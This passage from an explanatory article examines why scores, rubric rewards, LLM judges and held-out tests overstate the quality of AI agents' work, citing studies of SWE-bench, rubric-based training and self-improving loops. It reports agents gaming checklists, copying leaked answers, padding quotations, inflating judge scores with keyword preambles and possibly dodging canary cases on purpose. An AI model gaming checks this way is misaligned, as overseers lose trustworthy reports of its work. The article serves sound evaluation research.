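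The evidence for this conclusion is thin. On 54 directories, the percentages correspond to 25 exact matches in round 1, 23 in round 5 and 28 in round 6. Round 6 therefore improved on the original rubric by three directories. Each result came from a single run, and a model had supplied most of the reference ratings. Mean error also fell, but someone would need to repeat the test with other models to confirm the result.

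### Checklists as training rewards

Developers also use lists of pass-or-fail criteria, known as checklists or rubrics, to train language models. The reward is usually the weighted share of criteria that an answer meets. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* points out that meeting easy criteria can then make up for missing a critical one. Suppose a medical answer earns 5 points for an urgent warning and 1 point for each of five minor details. An answer with every detail but no warning earns half the points, the same as an answer with only the warning.

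Such rewards can still work well. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) describes training a 7-billion-parameter model with a separate checklist for each of 130,000 instructions. Of the methods compared, only this one improved the model on all five benchmarks, although a conventional reward model did much better on one of them. In early runs, the model sometimes gamed the checklists by giving an overview of an answer instead of the answer. The researchers then added a requirement to every checklist that the answer address the request directly.

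That study defines an acceptable answer as one that meets every requirement, but its reward averages the scores. *AdvancedIF* (2025) compares the two approaches directly, in training a model to follow complex instructions:

| Reward | Score after training |
|---|---|
| Share of criteria met | 53.6 |
| Half share of criteria, half all-or-nothing | 55.7 |
| 1 if the answer meets every criterion, otherwise 0 | 58.1 |

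The strictest reward worked best here. Part of its advantage may come from matching the benchmark, since the researchers note that tests of instruction following also tend to require that every criterion be met.

All-or-nothing rewards can hide partial progress when a task is too hard for the model. If a model meets each of seven criteria half the time, independently, it meets all seven in only 0.8% of its attempts. Learning to meet one of them every time raises this to 1.6%, so every attempt in a small batch would probably still earn zero. The average share of criteria met would rise from 50% to 57%, so a reward based on that share would credit the improvement. The result in *AdvancedIF* suggests that its model already met all the criteria often enough to avoid this problem.

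*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) proposes a compromise much like the essentials-first rule. The reward is zero if an answer fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two or more of them. Otherwise it is the weighted score for all the criteria, so partial progress can still earn some credit.

Combining verdicts strictly doesn't help if the verdicts are wrong. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* compares training with a weak judge to training with a stronger one. At regular intervals, three leading models rechecked the same answers against the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as satisfied. On medical questions, all three rejected 39% of the weak judge's new passes early in training and 65% later. With the stronger judge, they rejected between 15% and 21%, with no upward trend.

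About a third of the wrong passes occurred when a criterion required two things and the answer supplied only one. A criterion such as "names the drug and its dose" is a small aggregate if the judge passes an answer that gives only one of them. Splitting it into two checks would remove that ambiguity.

In *Autorubric* (2026), answers did not become detectably longer over 50 batches of training, and the model did at least as well as before on eight of nine types of instruction in a separate test. However, training had barely changed the model, whose KL divergence from its starting point was below 0.003. The result shows that a little training on a rubric can be harmless, but gaming often appears only later.

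### Effort moves to the threshold

A pass mark makes some improvements worth far more than others. For many years, the main published measure of secondary schools in England was the share of pupils who got a C or above in at least five GCSEs, the exams taken at about 16. Raising a pupil's grade from D to C could improve a school's figure, but raising it from G to E or from B to A could not. In 2000, the sociologists David Gillborn and Deborah Youdell described how schools concentrated extra help on pupils near the boundary, a practice they called "educational triage".

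In 2016, the government replaced this measure with Progress 8, which gives credit for improvement at every grade. This removed the cutoff between C and D by going back to an average, in which one pupil's gain can offset another's loss.

An agent with a limited number of experiments has the same incentive as those schools. If an item passes at a score of 0.50, the agent gains more from raising one item from 0.48 to 0.51 than from raising another from 0.10 to 0.45. A fall from 0.95 to 0.51 also wouldn't affect the result, because the item still passes. Recording the underlying scores would show both the rise to 0.45 and the fall to 0.51, even if the gate uses only the pass-or-fail results.

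The pass mark may also be set at the wrong level. Wahi's agents had to quote the faulty part of a contract, and a script compared each quotation with a human reviewer's. The score was the number of words the two shared divided by the number that appeared in either, and the pass mark was 0.50. Agents that quoted only the key sentence, or shortened a long passage with an ellipsis, often failed even though human readers judged their answers correct.

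Suppose the reviewer marked 40 different words and the agent quoted the 18 that mattered. The score is 18/40 = 0.45, which fails. An agent that quoted all 40 words plus 40 irrelevant ones would score 40/80 = 0.50 and pass. A loop using this check would reward padding, and making the check compulsory would only strengthen the incentive to pad.

### Requirements that nobody wrote down

Pass-or-fail gates protect only the behaviour they check. *Small but Mighty* (2026) measured how much ordinary software tests miss. GPT-5.4 rewrote parts of a coding agent's own program, and human annotators confirmed which of 470 rewrites changed the program's behaviour. The gate rejected a rewrite if it failed any test that the original had passed.

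| Tests used by the gate | Behaviour-changing rewrites rejected | Harmless rewrites rejected |
|---|---|---|
| The project's existing tests | 25.3% | 0% |
| Automatically generated tests | 59.9% | 4.0% |

With the existing tests, three-quarters of the behaviour-changing rewrites passed a gate that allowed no new failures. When more tests were generated from the original program, 40% of these rewrites still passed. Each decision with the added tests took 3.5 seconds and needed no language model. Because the generated tests are based on the program's present behaviour, they would also preserve any mistakes it already makes.

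Written criteria have a similar gap, because it is easier to list what a good answer should contain than every way it could go wrong. In the medical rubrics in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 90.2% of the weight went to things an answer should include and only 8.6% to errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of criteria the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for things to include, but fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for errors or unwanted content.

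Judges without the rubric then rated the trained model's answers on a seven-point scale. Completeness had risen by 1.07 points, but factual correctness had fallen by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. This happened even with the stronger training judge, so more accurate verdicts were not enough to prevent these declines. Adding criteria for accuracy and brevity might help, though the experimenters did not test this.

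*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that, if an agent may propose any program, no gate that always reaches a decision can both accept every improvement and reject every other change. Limits on running time and on the number of proposals make such a gate possible, but its guarantee covers only the score it measures, not anything people want that the score leaves out.

A gate can also accept false information if it is in the right form. Chang and Chang acknowledge that their gates check whether a record is consistent, not whether it is true. An agent could invent its evidence, fill in every field in the correct form and pass every gate, just as the invented trade records in ComtradeBench scored as well as the real ones.

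## What does independent ground truth add, and when does it fail?

A gate that accepts invented evidence in the right form needs something outside itself to compare the evidence with. Independent ground truth is evidence of true quality that meets three conditions:

- The agent cannot see or change it.
- It comes from a different process than the score, so the two are unlikely to share mistakes.
- It checks the content of the work as well as its form, which ComtradeBench's scorer did not do.

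Hiding the test items meets only the first condition. If the same LLM judge grades the hidden items, a preamble full of keywords it rewards will raise those scores too.

Adding more judges may not help either. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a small language model on school mathematics problems and rewarded the answers that the model itself judged correct. The share it approved rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that matched a hidden answer key stayed at about 20%. Zhou then had judges from three model families grade the wrong answers. Individually, the judges accepted 57%, 91% and 92% of them, and 55% were accepted by all three. If the judges' mistakes had been unrelated, that overlap would have been only 47%. Although the judges came from different companies, they were all influenced by how plausible an answer looked, whereas the answer key was not.

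### Automated tests against human review

In August 2025, the evaluation group METR compared an automated score with human judgement. Its *Research Update* describes 18 real tasks from two large open-source software projects. The tasks had taken the projects' own developers 1.3 hours each on average. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted each task several times. METR ran the developers' tests on the results, and its staff then reviewed one attempt for each of 15 tasks. They marked each attempt pass or fail on five kinds of fault, and counted it as ready to merge only if it passed on all five.

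The agent's code passed the tests in 38% of attempts, with a margin of error of 19 points. None of the 15 reviewed attempts was ready to merge.

| Fault | Attempts that failed the tests (11) | Attempts that passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests written | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or poor | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
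| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

The tests were a fair guide to whether the code worked, but to almost nothing else. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish an attempt that had passed the tests, about a third of the time the whole task had taken.

The agent had not gamed the tests, because it never saw them, and METR excluded the attempts in which the agent had found the original solution online. The gap came from work that the tests did not cover. A keep-if-better loop using these tests would not have favoured changes that closed it, since better documentation would not have changed the score.

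Only four of the reviewed attempts had passed the tests, so as many as 60% of all passing attempts could be ready to merge. The two projects also have unusually strict standards, and the reviewers did not work on either.

METR's later study, *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), addressed several of these weaknesses. Four maintainers of three well-known projects reviewed 296 patches by five AI models without being told who had written them. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real bug reports. The maintainers would not have merged about half of the patches that passed the automated tests, even after an adjustment for their own inconsistency. With that adjustment, the models' success rate was 24 percentage points higher when measured by the tests than when judged by the maintainers.

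Some rejected patches were only untidy, but others broke other code or did not fix the bug. The tests rarely failed acceptable patches. In a small check of patches that had failed the tests, the maintainers would have accepted a patch for only one of 27 bugs.

The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and current models may do better. The agents also had one attempt each, while a human developer would normally revise a patch after review. The study therefore measures how far the tests overstated the quality of these patches, not the best the agents could have done.

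Human approval has limits too, because a reviewer can judge whether code is readable but needs measurements to establish that it is faster. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 changes that coding agents had written to make software faster and that people had accepted. When the researchers measured the speed, 18 of the changes met their standard for an improvement, and nine made no significant difference or slowed the software down. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with the change also passed on the old code, so they could not show that the change had worked.

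### Using scarce results to correct a cheap score

Good evidence is often too slow or expensive to collect for every edit. *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to use a small amount of it. Their agents spent 34 days on the Virtual Cell Challenge, a public contest to predict how human cells respond when researchers suppress particular genes. The organisers scored at most two entries a day against hidden experimental data. The agents ran about 45 full evaluations a day on a local proxy they built from public data on other cells.

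The agents optimised the local proxy and used the official results to find out what was wrong with it. They rebuilt it when the two disagreed:

| Cells used for the local proxy | Correlation with the official score | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Two cell lines similar to the training data | 0.24 | Too easy, so it overstated the official score threefold |
| A stem cell line unlike the training data | 0.79 | Measured much more precisely than the contest's cells |
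| The same stem cells with some data discarded | 0.88 | |

The second version's problem appeared on day 16, when an entry gained 0.0115 on the official score but lost 0.010 on the proxy. Without the official result, the loop would have rejected a real improvement. The proxy's stem cells had about 54,000 RNA molecules counted per cell, against a median of 20,000 in the contest's cells, so their data were less noisy. Because the official formula adjusts for noise, the same prediction scored differently on the two kinds of cell. The agents randomly discarded counts from the stem cells until the precision matched.

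Another correction came from the researcher running the campaign. The official score is the average of six metrics, one of which gives zero to any prediction whose error exceeds a threshold. Every early entry had scored zero on that metric, so the agents could not tell whether a change had reduced the error. The researcher noticed the zeros, and the system added the error itself as a separate objective. The campaign's largest gain followed, accounting for 0.0448 of the total rise from 0.1041 to 0.2342.

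A proxy can correlate highly with the true score and still be unreliable for single decisions. If both scores were normally distributed, a proxy with a correlation of 0.88 would put two randomly chosen entries in the right order about 84% of the time. Successive versions of the same program are harder to order because they differ less. Wang and colleagues report that their first proxy predicted the direction of change correctly in two of six cases, and a simulation they added near the end did so in seven of ten.

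The organisers also scored each team's final entry once on three new cell lines. The agents' entry scored 0.2199 there, 94% of its earlier score, and other strong entries fell by similar amounts. This is good evidence that most of the improvement was not specific to the cells used for the daily results. But the campaign ran only once, with no parallel run that kept the original proxy, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from correcting it.

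### When the ground truth is wrong

Evidence can be independent of the score and still be false. Wahi's contract labels came from human reviewers, but the software that imported them marked a clause as acceptable whenever the record lacked a particular piece of text, even if the reviewer's comment described a violation. The software labelled one contract compliant even though the contract lacked tax clauses that the law required.

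The agent correctly reported the missing clauses, and the scorer counted this as a false alarm. The optimiser then deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions, which raised the score but made the agent worse at its job. The bad label would have produced one wrong mark in a one-off evaluation, but in a loop it led the optimiser to remove rules that the agent needed for every contract.

Wrong answers are also common in public benchmarks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of SWE-bench Pro, which has 731 public programming tasks. OpenAI had recommended the benchmark as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, and the best models' pass rate on it had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, while a separate review by five engineers per task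 found 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark is broken and withdrew its recommendation.

The tasks had four kinds of fault. Some tests required details that the instructions had not mentioned, some instructions left out requirements, some instructions were misleading, and some tests checked so little that an incomplete solution could pass. Weak tests inflate scores and the other faults mostly lower them, so the errors partly cancel in the average, but the individual tasks are no fairer. The reviewers looked only at tasks the filter had flagged, so the true number of broken tasks could be higher.

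The engineers judged about 66% of the tasks sound and found that the main flaw in another 9% was weak tests. A model that passed all of these and no others would score about 75%. The best model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed some tasks with unfair tests or instructions. It may have guessed the missing requirements or remembered the published solutions.

Checking labels against a second source helps only if the two have different errors. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that an automated grader can agree with human labels because they share an error, or because the reference answer measures the wrong thing.

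### Judges that answer first

An LLM judge becomes more independent of the work it grades if it solves the problem itself before comparing answers. Zhou tested this on wrong answers that the trained model had learned to make convincing. The judge accepted 71.9% of them when it saw the answer and was told to work through the problem before grading, but 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer first. The judge could still see the other answer, as long as its own did not depend on it.

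The reason is simple. A judge that accepts only answers matching its own will accept a wrong one only if it has made the same mistake. So

share of wrong answers accepted ≤ 1 − judge's accuracy on those problems

A judge that solves 93% of the problems can accept at most 7% of the wrong answers, while one that solves only a third could accept up to 67%. The method also needs answers that a program can compare, such as numbers or code output, so it would not work for essays.

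Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, tested what happens when the judge gets the problem wrong. A search generated 96 Python programs per run and kept those with the best combination of test results and marks from a judge, Claude Opus 4.8. Gozel counted the programs that scored at least 0.8 but failed a hidden set of tests:

| Task | Ordinary judge, two runs | Judge answers first, two runs |
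|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping intervals | 90 and 93 of 96 | 0 and 0 |
| Read durations written as text | 37 and 41 of 96 | 50 and 75 |

On the first task, the ordinary judge had quoted the faulty line of code as a reason for full marks. Having the judge write its own program first solved the problem completely, because that program was correct. On the second task, the judge's own program accepted badly written durations it should have rejected, and the judge rewarded the search for copying that mistake. In one run, the final programs passed 66.7% of the hidden tests, the same as the judge's program, while their average score was 0.99.

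Gozel found a cheap way to predict this: ask the judge to solve each task several times, and run its answers against tests it has not seen. The check cost about 15 pence for Opus 4.8. Opus never solved the duration task in three attempts and solved the interval task only once, so its perfect result when judging the interval task was probably partly luck. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and cheaper model, solved the interval task every time, and as an ordinary judge it was fooled by only 4 of 96 programs. A more capable judge is therefore not always safer for a given task.

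These results come from four small tasks, two of which were too easy for any gaming to appear. Gozel is also founding a company that assesses automated graders. Gozel examined 24 relevant default judges in popular evaluation software, and none of them solves the problem before seeing the answer it grades. Nine are instructed to work through the problem with that answer already in view. In Zhou's experiment, judges using this method accepted 71.9% of wrong answers.

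### How many held-out items are enough?

The most common independent check is a held-out set, which the agent neither sees nor optimises against, but these sets are often too small to be useful. Most of Wahi's had four to eight cases, so a single case moved the result by 12.5 to 25 points.

Small sets also miss damage. Suppose an edit breaks 10% of all the items that an agent might meet. The chance that none of the broken ones is in the held-out set depends on its size:

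| Held-out items | Effect of one item on the score | Chance of missing the damage |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25 points | 66% |
| 8 | 12.5 points | 43% |
| 19 | 5.3 points | 14% |
| 100 | 1 point | Less than 0.01% |

To have a 95% chance of including at least one broken item, the set needs 29 items if the edit breaks 10% of them and 299 if it breaks 1%. A loop needs more than that, because each time someone uses the set to choose between versions, a little information about it leaks into the choice.

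Wahi's largest set had 100 cases, 81 for training and 19 held out. After optimisation, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the training cases and 10.5 on the held-out cases. Wahi argues that such similar gains are unlikely to be a coincidence. But with only 19 held-out cases, 10.5 points is a net gain of two. Even if those were the only two results that changed, both would be new passes a quarter of the time by chance if the new version were no better. The result is encouraging, but it can't establish that the improvement carried over beyond the training cases.

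A judge tuned on a few examples can do much worse on others. Wahi also adjusted the judge of code quality on 15 directories until it matched the engineers' ratings on 80% of them. On all 54 directories, it matched the reference ratings on only 51.9%. If it still matched 12 of the original 15, it matched about 16 of the other 39, or 41%. Part of the drop may have occurred because a model, rather than the engineers, rated those 39.

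### Cases that no honest agent can pass

A faulty case in Wahi's contract set exposed the agents that copied stored answers. To pass it, an agent had to report a full stop in a standard introduction as a serious legal violation. Wahi now deliberately adds such cases and calls them canaries, after a security technique in which any use of a fake password reveals an intruder. A perfect score triggers an audit before anyone trusts the result. A canary takes little work to write and can reveal a leak even when nobody knows how the answers got out. Starting the audit whenever an agent passes a canary would be safer, because an agent can copy that answer and still fail another case.

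An agent that recognises a canary can avoid detection by failing it deliberately, though Wahi has not seen this happen. An agent that copies only some answers may also escape detection. If it copies 30% of its answers at random, one canary has a 30% chance of catching it, and five have an 83% chance. Canaries also reveal only leaked answers, so they would have missed the preamble of keywords that raised another of Wahi's scores.

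A canary also has to stay out of the cases the optimiser learns from. Otherwise the optimiser would treat it as a failure that needs fixing and might add a rule about full stops, just as it deleted the tax rules to satisfy a bad label.

The unfair tasks in SWE-bench Pro, whose tests check for something the instructions never mention, work a little like accidental canaries. A pass on one of them is a reason to investigate how the model met the unstated requirement. This is weaker evidence than a real canary provides, because a programmer can sometimes guess the requirement from the surrounding code.

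### Secrecy, chance and criteria set afterwards

*Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) discusses other ways to make a measure harder to game. It is about people in schools, companies and governments, so its advice needs some adjustment for AI agents.

| Proposal | How it hinders gaming | Main drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the measure secret | People cannot target what they do not know | Seems unfair, and rewards gradually reveal the measure |
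| Randomise the measure or its weights | Gaming pays off less often | Seems unfair, and random weights fit the goal less well |
| Use several different measures | Gaming one may lower another | More complicated, and each measure can be gamed |
| Settle part of the measure afterwards | Evaluators can discard results that someone has gamed | Late feedback, and room for favouritism |

Many of Manheim's objections to secrecy concern fairness and trust, which matter less when the participant is a program, so secrecy is more attractive for AI agents than for employees. The agent still needs a clear description of the goal, or it will have nothing to aim at except the score. The Virtual Cell Challenge combined secrecy with a clear description by publishing its scoring formula and hiding the data.

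Choosing checks at random prevents less gaming by an agent in a loop than by people. Suppose a loop scores each edit on three checks chosen at random from ten. An edit that games one check benefits only 30% of the time, which might discourage a person from making the effort. But an agent that proposes the same edit ten times has a 97% chance of benefiting at least once. If the edit does no visible harm on the other checks, the loop will eventually keep it.

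Combining different measures helps if an exploit that raises one lowers another. Manheim notes that testing students in more subjects doesn't stop those who cheat on tests. Zhou's three judges had the same problem, because a convincing wrong answer fooled them all. A judge, a set of tests and a measurement of speed would share fewer weaknesses.

Choosing the criteria afterwards works better at the end of a run than at each step. A reviewer who finds that a score rose because of a keyword preamble can discard that score and choose again among the saved versions. The loop doesn't have this information while it runs, so it may already have built a hundred edits on the preamble. Manheim also warns that evaluators may use the freedom to choose criteria late to justify what they already wanted. He suggests that an uninvolved person make the decision and that only part of the measure be left to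 decide afterwards.

### What good evidence costs

Evaluation can take nearly all the computing in a loop, even without human review. In Wahi's run on 100 cases, the models used about 15,000 tokens to diagnose failures, write an edit and review it, and about 45 million to test the agent. The virtual-cell campaign cost an estimated $7,703, excluding the laboratory work behind the organisers' hidden data.

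Expert time is more expensive. *Introducing FrontierCode*, from the AI coding company Cognition, describes a programming benchmark for which more than 20 open-source developers spent over 40 hours on each task. At that rate, 100 tasks would take over 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work for one person. Cognition reports that its benchmark wrongly accepts 81% fewer solutions than SWE-bench Pro.

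A developer can save time by reviewing only the edits that pass faster checks. Suppose an overnight loop tries 100 edits and keeps 10, and each review takes 20 minutes. Reviewing all 100 would take 33 hours, while reviewing the 10 it kept would take just over three. Reviewing only the final version would take 20 minutes, but if the work had got worse, the reviewer would not know which edit had caused the problem.

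### When experts disagree

Expert review cannot settle a question on which experts disagree. In its study of SWE-bench Verified, METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers would have merged only 68% of them. But on average they judged these patches about 90% of the way to acceptable, so much of the disagreement was about minor fixes.

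METR allowed for this by dividing the models' results by 0.68. If maintainers accepted 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score was 50%. This is a reasonable correction if the maintainers were equally inconsistent about human and AI patches. But the 68% is based on 47 patches, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 53% to 80%, and METR's margins of error do not include that uncertainty.

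Adding reviewers helps if they disagree because of mistakes. If three reviewers are each right 80% of the time and their errors are unrelated, the majority is right about 90% of the time. A majority vote is less useful if the reviewers want different things. If two of them care most about speed and one about readability, the vote will favour speed, and the agent will have no reason to write readable code.

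Cognition avoids the problem by letting each project's developers define what is acceptable. This works when somebody has the authority to decide. Manheim gives education as a case where nobody does, since people want schools to prepare students for work, encourage curiosity and produce informed citizens, and these aims can conflict. Manheim recommends structured discussion to find a compromise everyone can accept. If that fails, a measure built on incompatible goals is often worse than no measure.
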